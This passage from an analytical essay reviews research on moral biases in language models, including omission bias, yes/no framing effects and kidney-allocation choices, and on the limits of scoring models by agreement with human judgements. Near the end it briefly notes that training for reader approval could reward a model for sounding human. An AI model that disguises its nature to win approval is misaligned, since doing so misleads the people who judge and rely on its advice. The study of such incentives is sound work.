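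Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect or prevent such biases. This matters for the view that the public's judgements should be the standard, because people who decide cases consistently can still help produce an inconsistent AI adviser if developers ask them only which answer sounds better.

Weaker evidence also points to fine-tuning. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults. Most models gave more weight than the adults to moral concerns associated with liberals and less to those associated with conservatives. The pattern differed systematically between companies, and their fine-tuning methods could explain this. But the study used few questions and responses, and its author does not claim to have shown the cause.

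### Answers that change with the labels

All of this assumes that a model's answers reveal a preference about the case. Early research on the Moral Machine shows that this assumption can easily fail. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave versions of the self-driving car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the leading models of 2023. Most shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but many of their preferences were stronger. GPT-4, for example, was more consistent than people in favouring humans, larger groups and those obeying the law. Takemoto concluded that models might make more uncompromising decisions than people.

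A strong preference of this kind isn't necessarily an amplified bias. The human figures average over people who disagree, while the GPT-4 figures come from one system answering repeatedly. A single person with firm views would also seem uncompromising compared with the average of millions of people.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that Takemoto's program had not distributed the options evenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". The larger group, for instance, appeared under one label three times as often as under the other. A model that always chose the same label would therefore appear to base its choices on the number of lives.

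When Oh and Demberg changed the answer labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas, Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

They then balanced the options and tried 16 versions of the instructions on four models. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of cases. On pairs that differed in one respect, trivial changes to the instructions altered its choice between humans and pets 16% of the time on average, and its choice between more and fewer lives 22% of the time. Its choice changed 45% of the time for social status, 59% for age and fitness, and 70% for gender. Even its choice about the number of lives changed in 73% of cases when "Case 2" was listed before "Case 1".

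Takemoto's broad finding that models favour humans and larger groups partly holds up in this test, at least for the bigger models. GPT-4 still showed some consistent preferences on the balanced cases, though many differed from those Takemoto reported. These data don't reliably support the claim that models are more extreme than people.

The later studies are less exposed to the problem. Chu and colleagues asked for ratings on a scale, so there were no option labels to favour. Cheung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording, and the lean towards "no" is one of their findings about its effect. Their evidence on inaction depends on the harder-than-it-seems task of separating a preference for inaction from that lean.

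### Models released in 2026

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for omission bias on 218 cases in *OMIT the Action*, because they considered the 13 moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues too few. In one case, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both means the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, though some people would defend it as a principled refusal to interfere.

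| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
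| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Within each model family, the larger model answered "no" to both less often. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering also made "no" to both less common, but it sometimes made them answer "yes" to both more often, which is just as inconsistent.

These percentages would be lower for ordinary cases, because the team kept only cases on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on those cases and 12% on a sample of the excluded cases. More seriously, inaction always corresponds to "no" in this test, so a model that merely favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that favours inaction. The team also didn't test people, so the results can't show whether the models exaggerate a human bias.

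*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examined the lean towards "no" in ten 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A model that says "no" both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?" may favour the word itself, the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these explanations by independently varying the question, the order of the options and the labels in about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas.

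Each effect is a difference between two probabilities, *p*₊ − *p*₋. For the wording effect, *p*₊ is how often the model endorses a course of action when endorsing it means answering "yes", and *p*₋ is how often it endorses the same course when that means answering "no". A consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, scored −0.91 without extended reasoning. A model would get that score if, for example, it endorsed a course 5% of the time when that meant answering "yes" and 96% of the time when it meant answering "no". Of the −0.91, the words "yes" and "no" accounted for −0.70 and their printed position for −0.21. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced the words, the model had no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

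GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly the opposite problem. Its score on ordinary yes/no questions was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42, so it tended to agree with the question however Huang phrased it. More reasoning reduced this lean to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at its highest reasoning setting, but without reasoning it was sensitive to words, positions and labels.

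Current models therefore don't generally show the lean that Cheung and colleagues found in older ones, but the form of a question does generally affect their answers. Every model showed at least one such effect at every reasoning setting tested.

Much of the problem may come from demanding a one-word answer. Huang also let models answer in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, and these decisions agreed closely with the models' separate numerical ratings. A surgeon who reads a written recommendation should therefore be less exposed to an arbitrary "no" than a program that accepts only "yes" or "no". But written answers wouldn't remove a preference for inaction, because that preference affects what a model recommends, not just how it words the recommendation.

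### Irrelevant stories and faces

Outside a laboratory, people often mention things irrelevant to their question. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral, or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). The researchers drew on psychologists' reports that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes them less so.

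Unpleasant stories placed before a question made models less likely to choose the option that followed a moral rule. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, and the effect of unpleasant stories differed from that of neutral ones by little more than 10 points in any model. Most of the drop in Llama 3.2 3B therefore came from putting an unrelated story before the question, whatever its mood.

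Shaw and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for the first or last option can't explain the effect. The effect may be weaker in larger models. GPT-4.1, from 2025, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's conduct. The researchers didn't test people on the same stories and questions, and critics doubt some of the human experiments that inspired the study, so it is unclear whether the models share a human bias or have one that people lack.

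A bias about faces is a clearer example of amplification. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o inferred competence from people's faces more strongly than human participants did. The gap remained when the researchers replaced a choice between two faces with a nine-point scale, so the forced choice doesn't fully explain it. However, the instructions told the model to rely on its instincts when uncertain, which may have encouraged the bias. An AI adviser with this bias could favour one kidney patient over another because of a photograph.

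### Which routes the evidence supports

Simple systems that learn only from human verdicts will certainly pick up biases in those verdicts. Freedman and colleagues' kidney program took its ranking of patients from a survey, so any prejudice in the participants' answers about drinkers would affect how it broke ties. Language models could plausibly pick up biases from moral labels in the same way, but none of the studies described here tested this by fine-tuning copies of the same model on biased and corrected labels and comparing their advice.

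Fine-tuning as a whole is the best-supported explanation for these biases in language models, based on a comparison between versions of Llama 3.1. That comparison covers only the preferences for inaction and for "no", in one family of models from 2024. It doesn't establish that people's ratings were the cause.

Training text very probably passes on some biases. Chu and colleagues cite earlier research that traced gender bias in models' moral judgements to training text. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* offers preliminary evidence from choices with no moral content. Some models favoured options that had done well relative to their alternatives, even when this meant a smaller actual reward, and this could happen without fine-tuning. But the pretrained Llama 3.1 didn't show the two moral biases that its chatbot version did, so a bias in a finished model can't simply be attributed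 to its training text.

Choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores could favor the more biased one, though this appears to be untested. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases about who should get a kidney, and prejudice against drinkers determined the label in 100 of them. One version matches 95% of the 900 sound labels and none of the prejudiced ones, so it scores 85.5%. Another matches 90% of both the sound and the prejudiced labels, so it scores 90%. A developer who looked only at the total score would release the second version, which is more prejudiced and worse on the other cases.

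Selection could also remove a bias that people don't have. If the same benchmark asked every question in two opposite wordings, a version that always said "no" would contradict the human verdict on one of them and lose points. Choosing models that match human verdicts may thus protect users from errors peculiar to a model, but not from errors that most people share. To measure either effect, a company would have to keep the versions it rejected and test them for the same biases as the one it released.

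## What agreement with human judgements shows

Developers who release the version of a model that best matches people's moral judgements hope that it is also the version that is right most often. It may not be, because people make moral mistakes, and a model can match their judgements more closely by repeating those mistakes than by avoiding them.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect standard

Suppose for the sake of argument that every case has two options and that one of them is right. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI errs, *h* the share in which the human verdict is wrong, and *c* the share in which both are wrong. The AI errs alone in *e* − *c* of the cases, and people err alone in *h* − *c*. Those are the only cases in which they disagree, so

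agreement rate = 1 − (*e* − *c*) − (*h* − *c*) = 1 − *e* − *h* + 2*c*.

If people err in 20% of cases, four different systems would score as follows:

| AI system | AI errs (*e*) | Both err (*c*) | Agreement rate | AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people's verdicts | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Errs independently of people | 10% | 2% | 74% | 90% |
| Errs only where people also err | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
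| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The copy gets the highest score and gives the worst advice. The system that never errs scores only 80%, because it loses a point whenever people are wrong. The two systems in the middle are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 16 points because one makes its mistakes in the same cases as people do. Kilov and colleagues similarly argue that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths problems would reproduce their errors, so its success wouldn't show that it could do maths.

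A very high score can be a warning sign that the AI shares people's errors. The agreement rate exceeds 1 − *h* only if 2*c* is greater than *e*, which means that more than half of the AI's errors are in cases that people also get wrong. If people err 20% of the time, this must be true of any system that scores above 80%, whereas only a fifth of its errors would coincide with theirs if the errors were independent.

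The same agreement rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose a system agrees with people in 89% of cases, and people err in 20%. If the system is right in all of the 11% of cases where the two disagree, it errs in 9% of cases overall and is right in 91%. If people are right in all of those cases, the system errs in 31% overall and is right in 69%. Narrowing this range requires evidence about who is right when the two disagree.

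### Remedies from medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) notes that most conditions have no single error-free test to compare the new one with.

Anyone who turns to AI because human moral judgement is unreliable, and then scores the AI by its agreement with human judgement, is in a similar position to researchers testing new markers for sudden kidney injury. Doctors diagnose the injury partly from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, which can look normal while the kidneys are failing. *Perioperative acute kidney injury* says that researchers compare the new markers with creatinine even though its weaknesses were the reason for developing them. According to *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the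 ICU*, if a newer marker is high and creatinine is normal, the new marker may have found an injury that creatinine missed, or it may be a false alarm.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of remedies, describes formulas that correct a new test's results when researchers know how often the old test errs. In the moral case, if the AI's errors are independent of people's, its error rate is (1 − *h* − *A*) / (1 − 2*h*), where *h* is people's error rate and *A* is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 74% then gives the correct answer, 10%. But the formula requires a value for *h*. Medical researchers can sometimes find one by giving some patients a better test that is too expensive or invasive for everyone, but there is no better test of who should get a kidney. Only a more cautious version of the remedy carries over, which gives upper and lower bounds, like the range of 69%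 to 91% above. Even those bounds depend on an assumption about how often people are wrong.

Re-examining only the cases in which the two tests disagree is called *discrepancy analysis*. According to the same review, researchers typically advise against it because the results are biased. A hospital would be doing this if it sent its ethics committee only the cases in which the AI and the public disagreed. Even if the committee were always right, it would never see the cases in which both were wrong. The system that copies people would still score 100%, and the one with independent errors would score 92% instead of its true 90%. The committee would also need to see a random sample of the cases in which the AI and the public agreed.

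Expert panels can be adapted more easily from medicine to moral advice, since many hospitals already have ethics committees. When a new diagnostic test is evaluated, a panel of doctors reviews all the available evidence and decides which patients had the condition. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can dominate the discussion, that members may often disagree, and that seeing the new test's results can influence them. An ethics committee could have the same problems. It would also lack some of the evidence a medical panel uses, such as a patient's response to treatment, which can reveal that the first diagnosis was wrong.

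*Evaluation of Kato-Katz and multiplex quantitative polymerase chain reaction performance*, a study of tests for parasitic worms, describes two other ways of combining imperfect tests. One of them, a *composite reference standard*, uses a fixed rule. For moral cases, the rule might be to accept a verdict only if the public, doctors and ethicists all reach it. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would exclude most of the hard cases and wouldn't catch a prejudice that all three groups shared.

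The other method, *latent class analysis*, estimates how often each test errs from the pattern of agreement between several tests, without knowing any patient's true condition. In a simple version with three sources whose errors are independent, each pair of sources *i* and *j* gives an equation:

2*A*ᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*e*ⱼ).

Suppose the public errs in 20% of cases, and an ethics committee and an AI system each err in 10%. The public then agrees with each of the others 74% of the time, and the committee agrees with the AI 82% of the time. If each source is right more often than not, a researcher who knew only those three agreement rates could work out all three error rates, because each pair of sources gives one equation.

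But if the AI copies the public, the method gives badly wrong results. The AI then agrees with the public 100% of the time, and each of them agrees with the committee 74% of the time. Because the method counts the same opinion twice, its equations imply that the public and the AI never err and that the committee errs in 26% of cases. In fact the committee is the most accurate of the three. More complex versions allow for shared errors, but researchers have to make assumptions about how the errors are related. Language models learn from people's writing, so it isn't safe to assume that the models' errors are independent of people's.

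None of these remedies helps when a case has two defensible answers, because a disagreement then needn't mean that anyone is mistaken.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues looked at what agreement on verdicts can hide. They took 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS, the crowd-labelled dataset, avoiding items that factual knowledge alone could settle. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item. For three of the five parts, the labellers also chose their reasons from a fixed list, and the AI models did the same.

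The leading models' 88–89% agreement with the majority doesn't show that they do about as well as another person, because the similar figure for the annotators, 88.1%, measures how often they agreed with each other. With three annotators and two possible labels, 88.1% pairwise agreement means that the annotators split two to one on about 18% of items, so a typical annotator matched the majority on about 94%. That 94% is inflated, because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the majority.

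People and models differed most in their reasons when they judged excuses. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the most common choice was "irrelevant" among people (37.9%) and "morally wrong" among the leading models (57.0%). Several models even chose "morally wrong" for someone who wouldn't walk the dog because he had walked it the day before.

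People and models also cited different principles in these cases. Promise-keeping was the annotators' most common choice, at 26.9%, but it was much less common in the models' answers, which put more weight on harm, respect and justice. If a hospital has already promised its kidney to the 30-year-old, a system that gives too little weight to promises might advise the hospital to break that promise, even if the system agrees with people in every case that doesn't involve one.

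However, the annotators didn't agree much about reasons either. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. In cases about everyday right and wrong, the average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. In cases about excuses, it was 0.27 and 0.24. So an annotator's reasons overlapped only slightly less with a model's than with another annotator's.

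The leading models were much closer to each other, with an overlap of 0.69 in the everyday cases. They seem to share a pattern of their own, but it isn't far from the range of views among five people with similar Central European backgrounds. Agreement on verdicts was a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority label almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was much further from the annotators'.

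Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Their results show that a model can justify the same verdicts differently, which is weaker evidence about how it will judge a new case.

### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

Haas, May and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nature* why good answers may not show good moral reasoning. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence, a distinction that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the linguist Noam Chomsky. For Chomsky, competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge in particular situations. People who know a language well still make slips, so their performance can be worse than their competence. With AI, the concern is instead that a model may perform well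 without being competent.

When a model gives a sensible answer to a moral question, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned about the question or reproduced patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes the risk that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. A model that has learned from what people write about famous dilemmas will also tend to repeat their mistakes, which raises *c* and therefore its agreement rate. Testing the model on more famous dilemmas won't reveal the problem.

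Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models haven't seen and that would reveal when a model is guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples, reported in UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. People have presumably written little about such a case, so a model can't easily repeat an existing answer. A model that condemned the arrangement only because it sounded like incest would be responding to the resemblance rather than to anything wrong with the arrangement.

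They also want testers to change details within a question. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the first kind of detail and ignore the second. This test is harder to pass by copying, because a model has to get the pattern of changes right as well as the original verdict.

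A surgeon can rely on a laboratory machine that understands nothing about blood because technicians can check it against samples with known values. Nobody can check moral advice that way, so a surgeon who only wants good advice still has a reason to care whether the model giving it is competent. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it. This is convincing for unusual cases, because a good record on familiar cases is weak evidence about them. For routine cases, a long record of advice that nearly everyone accepts may be enough.

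May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. The answer depends partly on what counts as moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that current models lack it if it includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Decision support doesn't require all of these, because a person makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

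### Nine models and the kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models from 2024 and 2025 with people on three sets of choices between kidney patients. The first set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The second was Freedman and colleagues' survey of 28 pairs, and the third came from the cases Boerstler and colleagues used to study whether people's answers were stable. The researchers put each set to each model 30 or 60 times.

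On Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, every model had the same two favourite and two least favourite profiles as people, but the rankings differed in the middle. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking or health. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In the hospital's case, the DeepSeek models would therefore pick the 30-year-old because he is younger, and the other two would pick the 70-year-old because he drinks less. People also tend to favour the young, but about two thirds would choose the 70-year-old here because the younger patient drinks heavily and has had cancer.

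This kind of fixation barely lowers an agreement rate. A rule that always picks the younger patient, and otherwise ranks patients as people do, would match the public's ranking on 27 of the 28 pairs (96%), but not on the pair the hospital has to choose between.

The third set of choices shows the same problem on a larger scale. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In the controversial cases, most models often chose the patient most people rejected, a disagreement that a test made up mostly of easy cases would have missed. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

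The team also repeated the 14 pairs with the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models still rarely chose these, even though they were given only three facts about each patient.

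Finally, the team fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on the same people's other choices. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77% when flipping a coin was not an option, and from 45% to 66% when it was. A decision tree, a much simpler program, did about as well, at 78% and 64%. The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

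Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models still fail to express indecision when they should. The figures don't fully support this, because the models had no information about whose choice they were predicting. Suppose that in each case 30% of people would flip a coin, and a model does so at random in 30% of its answers. Its overall rate matches the human rate exactly, but 70% of its coin flips will coincide with someone who made a choice. A fairer test would compare how often people and models flip a coin in each case.

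### Whether each departure is an error

Dickerson and colleagues treat these differences as misalignment with human values, but they don't say which ethical theory is correct. A departure from people's judgements is an error only if there is further reason to think people's judgements are better, and the reasons vary from one departure to another.

When patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. If dependents shouldn't count, because counting them is unfair to people without children, the model should have had no preference. It is hard to think of a moral view on which caring for a child is a reason to be refused a kidney, so the model's preference is probably an error, and would be one even if most people shared it.

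Where the models and the public disagree, it isn't obvious whose judgements should be corrected. A utilitarian would approve of the weight that models gave to extra years of life, while someone who thinks that patients should wait their turn would side with the public. The weight that models gave to hours of work looks worse, because it penalises patients with disabilities. But the public's greater concern with obesity may also be a prejudice, unless it reflects a belief about medical risk.

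Choosing by a single attribute is harder to defend. A rule that always favours the younger patient would give a kidney to a 54-year-old over a 55-year-old who would live ten years longer with it. Even a utilitarian cares about age mainly as a sign of how much a patient will benefit. The ages in Freedman and colleagues' survey were always 30 and 70, so the survey can't show whether the DeepSeek models would favour the younger patient in a case like this. Some absolute rules are reasonable, though, such as never considering a patient's race.

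Recommending a patient instead of a coin toss isn't always a mistake. A coin toss is fair if two patients have equal claims, but the paper cites research suggesting that people also use one to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A model that recommends a patient in such a case may be giving useful advice, but it misleads the transplant team if it presents a close decision as a clear one.

The models were also much more uniform than people. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's choices. But, as in Takemoto's study of the Moral Machine dilemmas, this compares many people with a single system. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put many cases to the same system, so the spread of that system's answers is what matters. They are right that uniformity has larger effects in a model, because a popular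 model could decide a close call the same way in hundreds of hospitals, while one surgeon's views affect only her own patients. That is a reason to be careful about relying on one model, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are wrong.

### Agreement with reasons that people think came from AI

Some researchers ask people whether they agree with a model's answer instead of comparing it with an answer that people gave earlier. The result can depend on who people think wrote the model's answer, although this method seems more direct.

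Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected verdicts and justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5. The scenarios included trivial choices, such as when to buy a computer, impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley, and personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge. A further 230 people, nearly all in Britain, each read about 45 of the answers. For each one, they said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, earning a small bonus if they guessed correctly.

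The same three researchers released a preprint on the moral Turing test in 2024, and the article's data come from that spring, so the two are best treated as one line of research.

Readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. They agreed more with people's answers to the trivial questions but more with the AI's answers to the personal dilemmas, although the second difference was statistically significant only for the newer model. But readers agreed less with answers they *believed* came from AI in all three kinds of scenario, although this effect was not significant for the newer model's personal dilemmas taken alone.

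The researchers didn't tell readers who had written each answer. Readers may have marked an answer down because they thought a machine wrote it, or they may have disliked the argument and decided that only a machine would make it. Their reactions to phrases about costs and benefits fit either explanation. Readers tended to disagree with answers that used words like "lives" and "save", and in some of the experiments they also took such words as a sign of AI, though the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people identical answers and randomly label them as written by a person or by an AI.

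The preference for the AI's answers to personal dilemmas may also arise simply because the AI gives the majority's verdict more consistently than human writers do. Suppose 70% of people reject pushing the man off the bridge. A randomly chosen reader and writer would reach the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always rejects pushing him would agree with 70% of readers. The model would get a higher approval rate even if its reasons were no better than anyone else's. The newer GPT-3.5 rejected such acts very consistently, and the study didn't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the reasoning.

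In a third experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's justifications, simplify their language and add a few spelling mistakes. Readers then found the AI's answers harder to spot, and their accuracy on personal dilemmas fell below 60%. They still agreed less with answers they attributed to AI. A developer who trained a model to win approval might therefore reward it for sounding human.

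Suspicion of AI doesn't always lower its ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people could tell the model's explanations from the students', but had rated the model's higher. The gap was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. The GPT-3.5 models are several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues recommend that others repeat their tests on newer models, whose moral justifications have improved.

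Approval ratings can still help compare two models if readers see both sets of answers under the same label and the answers are similar in length and style. A comparison between a model and a person is less trustworthy, because readers' guesses about the source may affect their ratings of the two differently. Hiding who wrote the answers wouldn't remove any prejudice readers share.

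## How human judgements can be used in design and audit

A hospital can compare a kidney adviser's recommendations with people's judgements to find which ones to examine, though the comparison can't prove that the adviser is right. Researchers have published methods for most parts of such an audit, but nobody seems to have applied them all to one system. The audit described here is therefore hypothetical, but it uses published methods where they exist.

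### An audit of the kidney adviser

The hospital takes 200 pairs of patients from its records and collects judgements on them from patients on the waiting list, transplant staff and members of the public. It keeps the three groups' answers separate, because pooling them would let the largest group outvote the others and would hide any disagreement between groups. The Pittsburgh food charity's project also consulted donors, recipients and other groups. But no published method can settle which groups to include, because that depends on who is entitled to a say.

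Each participant then judges her pairs four times, in two wordings on each of two days. One wording gives a transplant's chance of success, and the other gives its chance of failure. At 15 seconds a choice, judging all 200 pairs would take over three hours, so each participant gets 40 pairs, which take about 40 minutes in total. Boerstler and colleagues repeated kidney choices over several days, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people differently framed versions of a case. No published audit of an AI adviser appears to have combined repeated choices with different framings.

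Combining them helps the hospital tell whether people's answers change because of the wording or because they waver. Someone who picks the 70-year-old on both days with one wording, and the 30-year-old on both days with the other, is probably responding to the wording. A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, as people did in Boerstler and colleagues' close cases, would produce this pattern by chance about 3% of the time (2 × 0.86² × 0.14²). If 15% of participants show it, the wording is almost certainly affecting some of them.

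The hospital next sets aside the answers that change too much between attempts. Keeping an answer only when all four attempts match would retain about 55% of the answers from people who waver this much, while requiring at least three matching attempts would retain about 91%. The hospital chooses the second rule and records the remaining answers as undecided. Savulescu and colleagues proposed screening out unreliable answers in this way, but there is no agreed cut-off.

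For some pairs, the majority will change with the wording. Since surgeons most need advice on close cases, the hospital keeps these pairs on a separate list and checks whether the adviser presents them as close decisions.

For the other pairs, the hospital uses a soft label to record how many people chose each patient. It also asks participants for their reasons, but only after the fourth attempt, so that having to explain a choice doesn't influence the earlier choices. Machidon and colleagues had people choose their reasons from a fixed list.

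The adviser then judges the same pairs in the same wordings many times. The hospital compares its verdicts and reasons with people's, and tests whether the stated reasons affect the verdicts. Suppose the adviser rejects the 30-year-old because his drinking could damage the new kidney. The hospital can add a specialist's report that rules this out. If the adviser still rejects him for the same reason, its explanation is unreliable.

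Finally, people examine the disagreements without knowing which side is the machine's. The closest published example is a pilot study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column. Their 187 participants included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students and people recruited online. Some rated single pieces of advice, and others saw both and chose the more useful one. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would not decide the result. All the dilemmas were published after GPT-4's release.

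The ratings showed no reliable difference between the two sources, and people picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The ethics experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the figure is weak evidence about experts in general. An audit panel would also need a different question, because advice can be useful to a reader without being right. The hospital should ask which recommendation is better justified and whether either is unacceptable.

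Suppose the public's answers are settled on 150 of the 200 pairs, and the adviser disagrees with the majority on 20 of them. The panel prefers the public's verdict on 12, prefers the adviser's on five, and finds both defensible on three. The hospital then looks for patterns. If most of the 12 involve patients who can't work, the adviser may be penalising disability. If the five involve drinkers whose illness was inherited, the public's answers may contain a prejudice that designers should keep out of the training data.

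The panel also checks 20 of the 130 pairs on which the adviser and the public agree, because both could be wrong. If the panel rejects the shared verdict on two of them, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the hospital would need a larger sample to say much about shared errors. Although the panel can make mistakes too, the hospital ends up with a list of disputed cases and the arguments about each, which is more useful for improving an adviser than a single score.

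### Building on experts' solutions

Human judgements can also enter the design directly. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022) describes METHAD, a program Meier and colleagues built to advise on ethical problems in hospitals. A user answers questions about a patient, such as whether she can make her own decisions and how much a treatment would help her. The program passes the answers through a network of weighted links representing three principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. It then shows how strongly it recommends the treatment.

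The team used machine learning to adjust the weights until the program's recommendations came close to ethicists' solutions to a set of cases. The recommendations matched the ethicists' solutions less closely on cases the team had held back for testing. This usually happens when a program learns from few examples, which is why an audit needs cases that played no part in the design.

METHAD couldn't choose between the hospital's two patients because it leaves out justice, which is the fourth principle in the framework it uses and the main issue in the kidney decision. An ethicist could add justice to the network, but she would first have to decide how age and past drinking should count.

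### Finding a mismatch and trying to correct it

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) used human answers to detect a difference in moral outlook between people and language models, then tried to correct it with instructions. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 dilemmas, many of them versions of the trolley problem, and asked each question at least 25 times. The human answers came from earlier experiments and from an online game about absurd trolley problems, whose players may not all have answered seriously. On average, people chose to sacrifice some lives to save others 52% of the time, and the models 64% of the time.

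The average of 64% combines very different rates across models. GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the answers, and the published figures imply that it intervened about 54% of the time, close to the human rate. The newer models intervened much more often.

The researchers then told the models which principle to follow. One instruction said that human dignity forbids trading lives, another said to save as many lives as possible, and a third said to balance the two concerns.

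| Instruction | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened | GPT-3.5 refused to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 24% |
| Never trade lives | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Balance dignity and lives saved | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% | 5% |

GPT-4 barely responded to the instruction about dignity, and GPT-3.5 mostly stopped answering. Only o3-mini followed it, which moved its answers further from people's. A legislature that had banned trading lives would consider this a successful correction, but a designer who wanted to match public opinion would not. Engel and colleagues are mainly interested in the legislature's position, because judges have to apply the law even where most people disagree with it.

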